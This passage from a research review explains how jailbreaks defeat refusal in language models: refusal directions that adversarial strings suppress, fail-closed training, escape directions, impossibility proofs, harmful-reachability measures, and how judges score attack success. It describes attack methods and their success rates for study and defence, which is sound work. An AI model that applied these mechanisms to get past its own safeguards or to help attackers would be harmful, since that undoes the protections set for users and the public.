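Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, later tried recovery training on five models and found that its benefit varied a lot. Averaged over six attacks, the success rate fell from 14.2% to 2.2% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 47.5% to 39.6% on Gemma 2 9B. After the training, Llama 2 also refused many more harmless questions that look harmful, answering 30% of a sample of 50 from XSTest, down from 72%.

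Newer training methods also aim to affect tokens later in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer. Across three models, average suppression over positions 20 to 100 was 9.0 with its method, compared with 3.3 with standard training on pairs of better and worse answers. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout responses to harmful requests, but only slightly on general requests. These measurements show that training changed the later tokens. They don't by themselves show that the models are harder to jailbreak, because an attacker may find an input that leads to a different kind of answer.

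### A direction for refusal

A language model represents each token in a text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates this vector at every layer. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as sentiment or the language of a text, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

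They gave each model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the vectors at the markers between the user's message and the answer. They then took the difference between the averages:

r = (mean vector for harmful instructions) − (mean vector for harmless instructions).

Each instruction has its own topic and wording, but averaging over many instructions tends to cancel these out. As a result, r mostly reflects what the harmful instructions share and the harmless ones lack.

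This difference could easily reflect something else about harmful instructions, such as more words about weapons, without affecting the answer. Arditi and colleagues tested this by intervening while the models ran. When they removed the part of each vector that lay along r, the models largely stopped refusing a new set of 100 harmful requests. Adding r while a model processed harmless requests made it refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

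The two interventions together are strong evidence that the direction helps cause refusal in these models, but they don't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues note that r might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself, and the excuse about yoga would fit that reading.

Removing a direction requires control over the model's internal computation, so it isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here. To connect the finding with jailbreaks, the team examined one adversarial string that worked on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ran each of 128 harmful requests by itself, with the adversarial string, and with a random string of the same length. The vectors pointed strongly along r for the plain requests and for those with a random string. With the adversarial string, they looked much like the vectors for harmless requests.

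Arditi and colleagues also found part of the mechanism in the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. The eight heads that contributed most to r normally drew on the harmful instruction, but with the adversarial string in place they drew mainly on the string and carried less of the instruction forward. This result comes from one string on one very small model, and Arditi and colleagues don't claim to have explained such strings in general.

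Coalson and Hong measured the refusal direction under six kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, automated rewriting and fixed human-written templates. All six weakened it, by up to 83%.

### One direction or several

The word "single" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper has not held up well. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used gradients to search for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Such a region is a cone. Given perpendicular directions b₁ … b_n, it contains every combination

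λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_n b_n, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and tested the effect of removing each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those due to safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. The directions differed, though those for safety and content policy were more alike than the rest. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The proposed explanation is that a shared core of internal features governs whether the model refuses, while other features affect how it words the refusal.

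Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study that found one direction for harmfulness, at the user's instruction, and another for refusal, at the markers after the instruction. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left the internal sign of harm in place, so the model complied with requests that it still represented as harmful.

The main experiment by Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to disable refusal, which is compatible with there being others. Coalson and Hong confirmed this on four models. Removing one direction made the models give harmful answers far more often, so the extra directions don't act as a backup.

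### Building a backup

Engineers call a system fail-open if it allows access when part of it breaks, and fail-closed if it then denies access. An electric lock that opens when the power fails is fail-open. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, and in February 2026 they proposed a training method to make it fail-closed.

The method works in rounds. In each round, the program finds a direction that controls refusal in the current model. It blocks that direction and all those found earlier, and then trains the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. The model can't rely on any of the old directions, so it has to develop another way of refusing. On harmless requests nothing is blocked, and the training keeps the model's predictions close to the original. The total objective is

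L = L_safe + λ · L_util,

where L_safe is low when the model refuses harmful requests with the directions blocked, L_util is low when its harmless answers stay the same, and λ sets the balance. Coalson and Hong used ten rounds and λ = 1, with 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones.

They tested the result on five models with six attacks. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks and the share of 50 harmless XSTest questions that each model answered.

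| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, fail-closed | XSTest answered, original | XSTest answered, fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Across all five models, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time. But on Gemma 2 9B, an attack that scrambles word order still worked on 21.5% of requests, down from 82%.

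Coalson and Hong describe the effect on over-refusal as minimal. The models answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average, but that figure includes ordinary requests, which almost every model answers. On the XSTest questions alone, the average fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, even though the training data included 200 other questions from the same test. The rival defences mostly did worse on this measure, but over-refusal still rose noticeably, especially in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B.

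To check whether the backup worked as designed, they removed all ten directions found during training from the retrained Llama 3 8B. The rate of harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%. They then trained a comparison model, blocking only the newest direction in each round. Removing its ten directions raised the rate to 97%. The comparison model had learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but they depended on one another.

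The jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, and no attack suppressed all five at once. The other five were barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures, so describing the ten directions as independent pathways would be an oversimplification.

Three of the six attacks were optimised directly against each retrained model, which makes this a harder test than reusing old prompts. But nearly all of the six ran with default settings, and none was designed to suppress several directions together, which an attacker who knew about the defence would presumably try.

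Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, apply a similar idea to individual neurons. Earlier studies had found that much of a model's safety behaviour depends on a few thousand neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually switch off these neurons during training, which teaches the model to refuse without them. On four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, they report that some attacks succeeded up to 90% less often. The retrained models were also more resistant to the removal of a refusal direction, although the training hadn't targeted directions.

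### Escape directions

The two training methods assume that spreading refusal out will make it harder to override. The conditional trade-off that Chen and colleagues derived in May 2026 suggests that some weakness will remain. They use the name refusal-escape directions for the small input changes that move a model towards answering without altering how it represents the harm. To trace these directions to parts of the network, they prove that each one is an exact sum:

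R = S_norm + S_attention + S_feed-forward + S_residual + S_terminal.

The first four terms come from the standard operations in each layer, which rescale the vectors, move information between tokens, transform each vector separately, and add the result back to the earlier vector. The last term instead measures how far the choice between answering and refusing depends on something other than the request's harmful meaning, so it would be zero if a model refused purely because a request was harmful.

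The attention and feed-forward parts must cancel the rescaling, adding-back and terminal terms unless special conditions hold. The proof that this cancellation can conflict with usefulness assumes that the functions involved are real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness. If two such functions agree on one small region, they must agree everywhere on the larger connected region around it. So if the network cancels the escape directions exactly on harmful inputs, its behaviour on nearby harmless inputs is fixed too, and that behaviour will usually not produce good answers.

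The argument depends heavily on the word "exactly". A smooth function can come arbitrarily close to one target in one region and a different target in another. The theorem rules out perfect cancellation, but the escape directions could still be made so weak that they hardly matter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they haven't proved the conflict for any particular model.

Their experiments used five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. For each model and each of five attacks, they collected 100 harmful prompts that the model refused and jailbreak versions that it answered. They converted each pair to vectors of the same length, padding the gaps with blanks, and moved gradually from the refused prompt to the jailbreak. In a substantial share of cases the model gave a harmful answer before the halfway point, and in many within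 the first 5%. Almost all of the movement towards answering was along the escape direction, and the terminal term contributed most consistently.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues defined the escape direction, from refusing to answering, by comparing the two prompts in each pair, so a path from one prompt to the other should follow it. They also represented the harmful meaning by one dimension out of many thousands. Removing a single dimension usually changes a vector very little, and this alone may explain why the escape direction accounts for most of the movement. They leave comparisons with failed jailbreaks and harmless rewordings to future work, along with tests of whether suppressing escape directions stops attacks. Arditi and colleagues had run that kind of causal test on the refusal direction, so their claim has firmer support.

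### Rival explanations or different levels

These accounts mostly describe the same process at different points. An escape direction is a change to the input that makes refusal less likely. The refusal direction appears in the model's internal state at the markers just before the answer, where the model chooses its first token. Shallow alignment describes the resulting output. If the refusal direction is strong, the model opens with an apology and then continues by ordinary text prediction.

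*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer and read the activations there. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly these activations separated harmful answers from harmless ones. The activations at the last ordinary token gave a much weaker signal. So a model may still represent the harm deep into an answer, but in a form that mostly affects what it writes at the start of a turn.

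The accounts suggest different remedies, and Coalson and Hong's comparison offers a rough test. After recovery training, which follows from shallow alignment, attacks still succeeded 11.1% of the time on average. The rate was 3.3% for a method that trains the model to refuse with one direction removed, and also after forced openings, and 1.6% for Coalson and Hong's own method. This might suggest that the internal structure of refusal matters more than its depth in the output.

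But latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations to produce harmful output and trains the model to resist, left an attack success rate of 2.1%. Its difference from the fail-closed method fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Because latent adversarial training makes no assumption about refusal directions, training against strong internal attacks of any kind may explain much of the improvement. Redundancy probably helps too, since on Gemma 2 2B a version of the fail-closed method that blocked only the newest direction had about five times the attack success rate of the full method.

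### From small open models to frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

| Finding | Models in the main experiments | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | Llama 2, Gemma | 7 billion parameters |
| Refusal direction | 13 models from five families | 72 billion |
| Fail-closed training | Five models from four families | 14 billion |
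| Escape directions | Five models from three families | 14 billion |

The refusal direction has the widest support. Arditi and colleagues found it in every model they tested, across a 40-fold range of sizes, but warned that their finding might not generalise to larger or proprietary models. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) examines this question in an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters.

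The evidence that safety alignment is shallow comes from a narrow set of models. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described the safety alignment of current models as known to be shallow, citing Qi and colleagues. They had measured two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Gemma, because they thought the safety training of these models was the closest among open models to that of frontier products. That was a reasonable choice in 2024, but some developers have since changed what they train for. For example, a model trained to give safe-completions often doesn't open with a stock apology, and if a model reasons before answering, whether it refuses may be determined long before the first visible word.

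Developers can repeat these measurements on their commercial models, but outsiders can't, because they would need the weights and, for shallow alignment, the base model too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, including during a jailbreak. Anthropic later published a short note on a failed jailbreak in *Circuits Updates* (2025), and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Case studies like these can show how one attack triggered or got around a refusal, but not how often the same mechanism operates across thousands of prompts.

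Even a full set of such measurements would cover only the chat model's own refusals. A separate safety classifier can block an answer no matter how it begins, and removing a direction from the chat model's activations does not change the classifier.

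## Proofs that some jailbreak always exists

The attacks described so far show that particular models have jailbreaks. Some researchers have tried to prove more generally that whole classes of systems must have jailbreaks, however carefully developers train or guard those systems. If such a proof is sound, developers can make jailbreaks rarer or harder to find but can't eliminate them. How much a proof shows depends heavily on its premises. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed theorems of this kind and found that some were too specific, or relied on implicit assumptions that limit where the theorems apply.

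### Two sources of text

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a blend of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. If P(s) is the probability that the model produces a text s when it has no prompt, then

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s),

where P₋ is the ill-behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the first. Pretraining supplies both sources, and refusal training then makes α small.

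A prompt changes the balance, because it is evidence about which source the text comes from. By Bayes' rule, the ill-behaved source's share after a prompt s is

w(s) = α · P₋(s) / P(s).

Suppose α is 1%, and the attacker writes sentences that are each five times as likely under the ill-behaved source as under the well-behaved one. The odds for the ill-behaved source start at 1 to 99, and every sentence multiplies them by five.

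| Sentences in the prompt | Odds | Share of the ill-behaved source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20.2% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 55.8% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86.3% |
| 5 | 3,125 to 99 | 96.9% |

After three sentences, the model mostly behaves like the bad source, which began with 1% of the weight. If that starting weight α were one in a million, or 10,000 times smaller, the attacker would need nine sentences to give the bad source a majority, only six more than before.

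Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions:

1. α is greater than zero.
2. Each further sentence from the ill-behaved source favours that source, on average, by more than some fixed amount β, however much text came before. The measure is the KL divergence, and in the example β is log 5, or about 1.6.
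3. The ill-behaved source's average score stays at or below some negative number γ after any prompt.

Then for any small ε, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is about

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

With α = 1%, β = 1.6 and ε = 0.1, this comes to a little over five.

Further theorems, some with extra assumptions, cover common precautions. If a developer puts instructions to behave well before the conversation, the prompt only has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. If the developer samples n answers and sends only the best-behaved one, the bound on prompt length rises by (log n)/β, which for 100 answers is less than three extra sentences in the example.

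### Are real models such mixtures?

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so the equation for P(s) assumes almost nothing by itself. The proof depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. The ill-behaved part must stay bad after every possible prompt, including one that argues for good behaviour, and remain distinguishable from the other part indefinitely.

Wolf and colleagues say that, within their framework, their result applies to any behaviour the model has some probability of showing. This does not hold in general outside the framework. If a model ignored its prompt and made each sentence abusive with a probability of one in a million, abuse would always be possible, but no prompt would make it more likely. An ill-behaved source that stays bad would have to produce texts in which every sentence is abusive, and the share of such texts shrinks towards zero as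 they get longer. No fixed α above zero works, so the theorem doesn't apply. Real models do respond to their prompts, but a developer could try to make harmful output depend on them much less.

The recovery training that Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 seems to do some of this. If the model is a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, the start of a harmful answer is strong evidence for the ill-behaved part, so the model should continue the answer. After the training, it rarely did. The training presumably made such openings more probable under the well-behaved part too, so they became weaker evidence. The theorem would still hold if some other kind of text distinguished the two parts, but the experiment doesn't show whether any did.

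Nobody knows how to extract the two sources from a real model. For their experiments, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. They then prompted the original model with text sampled from this copy. The original's behaviour shifted towards the copy's after about three sentences, which roughly matched the length they had estimated from the theory. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

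Their estimates of log 1/α ranged from 18 to 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Text from such a source would almost never appear without a prompt. But the estimates of β were also high, at 5 to 20, so a typical sentence multiplied the odds of that source by at least 150. In a similar test on the pretrained Llama 2 model, β was about a fifth as large as in the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

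These experiments support the claim that a few sentences can change how a model behaves. They are weaker evidence for the mixture itself, since a model that only imitates the style of its prompt would give similar results. The experiments also tested attitudes, such as hostility to immigration, and the theorem covers only the next sentence. Getting a model to express an unpleasant opinion is quite different from getting it to write long and accurate instructions for something dangerous.

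### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assumes only that an AI system works by computation. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. NIST's announcement described the result as a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

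The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. Vassilev considers a policy Π, the set Γ of prompts that the policy blocks, and a checker, which is a program that verifies proofs. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, let T be the statement

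"every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The set Γ is infinite, because an attacker can always add harmless words to a blocked prompt. So T is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

A program can go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T. This program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus some instructions of fixed length. For n = 1,000,000, the number takes 20 bits, so the whole program can easily be shorter than n bits. If it output a prompt x, a short program would have produced a prompt that the checker had certified no short program can produce. The program therefore never outputs anything, and the checker can't verify T for any prompt for which T is true. The phrase "the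 smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" leads to a similar contradiction, since it describes that number in eleven words.

This argument establishes a limit on what a checker can verify. It doesn't support Vassilev's further conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unverifiable statements are about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. They also concern prompts in Γ, which the policy already blocks. A policy that blocks every prompt satisfies the theorem's conditions, yet no prompt evades it.

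The link between unprovable truths and successful jailbreaks is therefore an analogy. It fails because a guardrail must either allow or block a prompt, even when it can't prove whether the prompt is harmful. If a guardrail blocks every prompt that it can't prove harmless, and its proofs are sound, no harmful prompt gets through. Incompleteness would then cause it to refuse some harmless prompts, but would not allow a jailbreak.

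Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table listing the right decision for each one exists in principle. Vassilev says nobody could build it in practice, because the Earth doesn't have the resources to go through all the prompts.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states the trade-off with usefulness more carefully, for programs that an AI agent might run. It calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. For dangers that depend on what a program computes, no algorithm can be both. A guardrail that blocks everything is sound but not complete, so it is consistent with the theorem. The result doesn't transfer directly to chat prompts, because working out what an arbitrary program will do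 can be impossible when the program may never stop. A chat model with a limit on answer length always stops, so a developer can run it and inspect the answer.

Vassilev may well still be right that every general-purpose chat model has jailbreaks. Experiments give good reason to think so, but his proof adds little to that evidence.

### The probability behind a refusal

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues measured how much harmful output remains likely when a model refuses. A refusal is only one of the answers that a model might give to the same prompt. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define the harmful reachability of a prompt x as

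H_L(x) = Σ P(y | x),

where the sum covers every continuation y of L tokens that a judge labels harmful. It is the probability that the model, sampled once, starts down a path that the judge considers harmful.

With tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, there are too many continuations to sum over. Kapoor and colleagues built a tree of the most likely ones, keeping at most two tokens per branch at each step and stopping after eight steps, which leaves at most 2⁸ = 256 continuations to judge. They didn't count the discarded tokens as harmful, so the method can underestimate the probability of harm, but it can overestimate it only if the judge makes mistakes.

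They tried this on 100 harmful requests and four small open models. They also used 18 standard jailbreak templates, such as personas and fictional framings, and recorded the highest reachability any template produced.

| Model | Attack success, plain request | Harmful reachability, plain request | Attack success, any template | Highest reachability, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.4% | 100% | 90.6% |
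| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 100% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 21.1% | 100% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.2% | 76.7% | 14.4% |

All four models refused every plain request when they always picked their most probable token, but Mistral's harmful reachability was about 100 times Llama's. The Qwen models started at about a fiftieth of Mistral's level and ended above it once the attacker used templates, so a low probability of harm on the plain request was poor protection for them. The mixture picture would explain this if a template shifted the odds a lot in the Qwen models, but the experiment did not test this.

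Eight tokens are rarely enough for a harmful answer, so the method mostly measures harmful openings, much like the surrogate objectives of 2023. To test whether these openings predicted harmful answers, the team combined 30 requests with all 18 templates, sampled 100 answers to each combination, and had a different model judge them. Combinations with higher reachability tended to give more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request made attacks 2.6 to 7.4 times as successful as choosing one at random.

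Kapoor and colleagues also define a measure for an attacker limited to q queries. It is the highest harmful reachability among the prompts the attacker has tried. The impossibility arguments concern an attacker who can search forever, while this measure shows how quickly the danger rises as q grows.

### Filters, limits on attempts and missing knowledge

The mixture theorem describes a chat model by itself, but many products also run a safety classifier on the model's answers. The closest case that Wolf and colleagues cover is a system that chooses the best of n answers. That system always sends one of them, whereas a classifier can block them all. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an attacker who has pushed the model into bad behaviour can also get the result past the classifier.

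Under standard cryptographic assumptions, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) finds significant computational barriers to filtering either prompts or answers. It concludes that developers can't make a model safe just by placing separate filters around it. This is a better argument against relying on classifiers than an appeal to Gödel, because it concerns the filtering task itself. But the result only limits what filters can guarantee, and a filter without a guarantee may still stop nearly all the attacks that people try.

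Limits on attempts help most against attackers who rely on luck. If a request has a harmful reachability of p, the chance of at least one harmful opening in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 20%, at least one of ten tries succeeds 89% of the time. With p = 0.2%, that falls to 2%, and the attacker needs about 350 tries for an even chance. A provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests could make the second attack impractical. Suspensions are much less effective against an attacker who can prepare elsewhere. Wolf and colleagues show that, under one further assumption, most sufficiently long prompts sampled from the ill-behaved source will work, so an attacker with a good stand-in for that source might need only one attempt.

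The proofs also don't cover a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Vassilev limits his claim to systems that contain the unwanted information, and the mixture theorem applies only if the ill-behaved source can produce the harmful output. If a model never learned a synthesis route, a prompt might get it to answer, but its instructions would probably be wrong. Leaving material out of pretraining could therefore prevent some harms that refusal training can't. This works less well for dual-use knowledge, such as how to find security holes, which a useful coding model needs.

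### Existence and cost

Even a correct proof that a jailbreak exists wouldn't show how hard it is to find. Most security depends on successful attacks being too hard to find, not on their being impossible. Anyone could guess a 128-bit encryption key, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Cryptographers don't consider this a flaw in the cipher, because an attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need around 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average.

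Vassilev takes much the same view of AI systems. His proof does not show how to construct an adversarial prompt, and NIST reports that he wants developers to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible even if his theorem does not show what he thinks it does.

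But so far, jailbreaks have been much easier to find than encryption keys. GCG's usual search takes about 2¹⁸ queries, while there are 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit keys. Commercial models with more safeguards can be far harder to attack, but many attackers have access to a few days of computing.

Cryptographers can also make attacks harder by a predictable amount, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys. Nobody has found a comparable setting for refusal training. In the mixture theorem, making the bad source ten times rarer lengthens the prompt by only (log 10)/β sentences, which is less than half a sentence for the lowest β that Wolf and colleagues estimated. A longer prompt would be much harder to find by blind guessing, but an attacker can avoid blind guessing by sampling from a fine-tuned copy of an open model.

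A jailbreak is also easier to share than a key. A stolen key decrypts only the messages encrypted with it, while a prompt that took days to find may work for anyone who copies it, and sometimes on other companies' models. The developer can respond by blocking that prompt and its close variants, whereas the designer of a broken cipher has to replace it. The effort required of attackers then depends on how long each jailbreak keeps working and how quickly they can find another.

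## What counts as a successful jailbreak, and how it is measured

Researchers usually use the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack works, to measure how easily a model can be jailbroken. This rate depends on who or what judges the answers and on whether the attacker gets one attempt at each request or thousands. These choices can affect the rate more than the attack itself does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that scored 96.0% under one test of success and 2.7% under another, on the same three models.

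### Four meanings of success

An attacker who gets past a model's refusal may still gain nothing, because the answer may be off topic, wrong, or correct but already available in a library.

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse questions about cooking. A user asks it to play a pirate and explain how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, how to peel the egg, and how to store leftovers. The chatbot answers in character, recommending that the user boil the egg for 20 minutes and peel it under running water, then tells a story instead of explaining storage. Boiling an egg for 20 minutes gives a hard yolk. The peeling advice is sound, but it is already in the user's cookbook.

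| Test | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model avoid refusing? | It refused none of the three questions | 3 of 3 |
| Is the answer on topic? | It covers boiling and peeling | 2 of 3 |
| Is the answer correct? | Only the advice on peeling is right | 1 of 3 |
| Does it give help the user lacked? | The user already had the only correct part | 0 of 3 |

All four scores are reasonable for some purpose. A developer checking whether refusal training withstood an attack may need only the first. Someone estimating how much danger a jailbreak adds needs the last, which is by far the hardest to measure.

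Attack papers have rarely used the same test for success. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven that defined and detected it, no two in the same way. Some checked for refusal phrases, while others used a language model to judge whether the answer was harmful, whether it addressed the request, or whether it broke a company's usage policy.

Huang and colleagues propose counting an attack as successful only if the model answers a harmful question as completely and directly as it would a harmless one, because safety training exists to stop a model from treating the two alike. Under this strict definition, the pirate's answer is a failed attack. So is a set of dangerous instructions with one step missing, even if the attacker already knew that step.

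### From word lists to language models

The earliest methods searched each answer for particular phrases. Carlini et al. (2023) looked for a chosen toxic phrase, while many later studies looked for stock refusals and counted any answer without one as a success. Researchers also tried classifiers built to detect toxic content. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that toxicity is the wrong thing to measure, since an answer can be abusive without doing what the user asked, or give dangerous instructions in neutral language.

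Two projects from 2024, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, compared the answer with the original request instead. The HarmBench team fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to read both and decide whether the answer did what the request asked for. The StrongREJECT team was concerned about "empty" jailbreaks, in which a model appears to comply but says nothing useful. Their judge is a language model that decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

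z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. This scoring method is much better than a keyword search, but the judge can still rate a wrong answer as convincing, especially if it is no more accurate on the subject than the model that produced the answer.

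Newer judges break the task into parts. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, much as in the egg example. JailMeter first removes material irrelevant to the original question, such as a character's banter or a fictional frame, and then evaluates the rest. It does this because such material caused errors in judges that evaluated the whole answer.

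### How well judges agree with people

In September 2026, Mu tested six of these judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. One set, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers, including refusals. The other has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, and Huang and colleagues had removed the obvious refusals to make the set harder to judge. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave them all the same one so that differences between them would come from their methods.

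JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came next with 89.5% and 93.0%, followed by HarmBench. Huang and colleagues, who built the second set, had reported 97.27% for JailMeter on it, but JailMeter did worse than JADES on that set in Mu's test. The change of underlying model may explain part of the difference.

These accuracies overstate how well the judges work. People labelled only 73 of the 330 answers in the second set as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge, which asks a language model for one overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successes were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it marked about 85 answers as successes, 55 of them correctly, and missed another 18. It would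 therefore have reported a success rate of 26%, close to the human figure of 22%, because the successes it marked wrongly and those it missed mostly cancelled out. There is no reason to expect this for every attack.

### Different judges, different winners

If a judge made the same errors on every attack, its success rates would be wrong but would still rank the attacks correctly. Nguyen and colleagues show that this often fails. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 50 harmful requests. They then judged the answers with a search for refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with a larger Qwen3 model that applied StrongREJECT's criteria. Averaged over the three models, five of the attacks scored as follows:

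| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to two of the judges and the worst according to the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but gives the user nothing. These small models may not have known languages such as Zulu and Guarani well enough to do more.

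The judges can't be ordered from lenient to strict, because the classifier counted fewer successes than the StrongREJECT criteria on fiction and far more on translation. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting. The same Qwen3 model also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which may have helped that attack rank first. The experiment shows that the ranking of attacks depends on the judge, but not which ranking is right.

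The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. The same paper describes a persuasion attack that scored zero on every model under a word search but up to 43% on GPT models under another judge, so word searches don't always overstate an attack's success.

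### How to fool a judge

A judge can make two kinds of error, which researchers measure separately as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answers marked as successes that are real successes, and recall is the share of all real successes that the judge marks. Gao (2026) measured both in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, using 596 answers that people had labelled for HarmBench.

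| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The classifier caught nearly all the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones. The other three judges were small general-purpose models that Gao prompted for the task, and they missed many or most of the harmful answers.

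If precision and recall are known, the true rate can be estimated from the reported one:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

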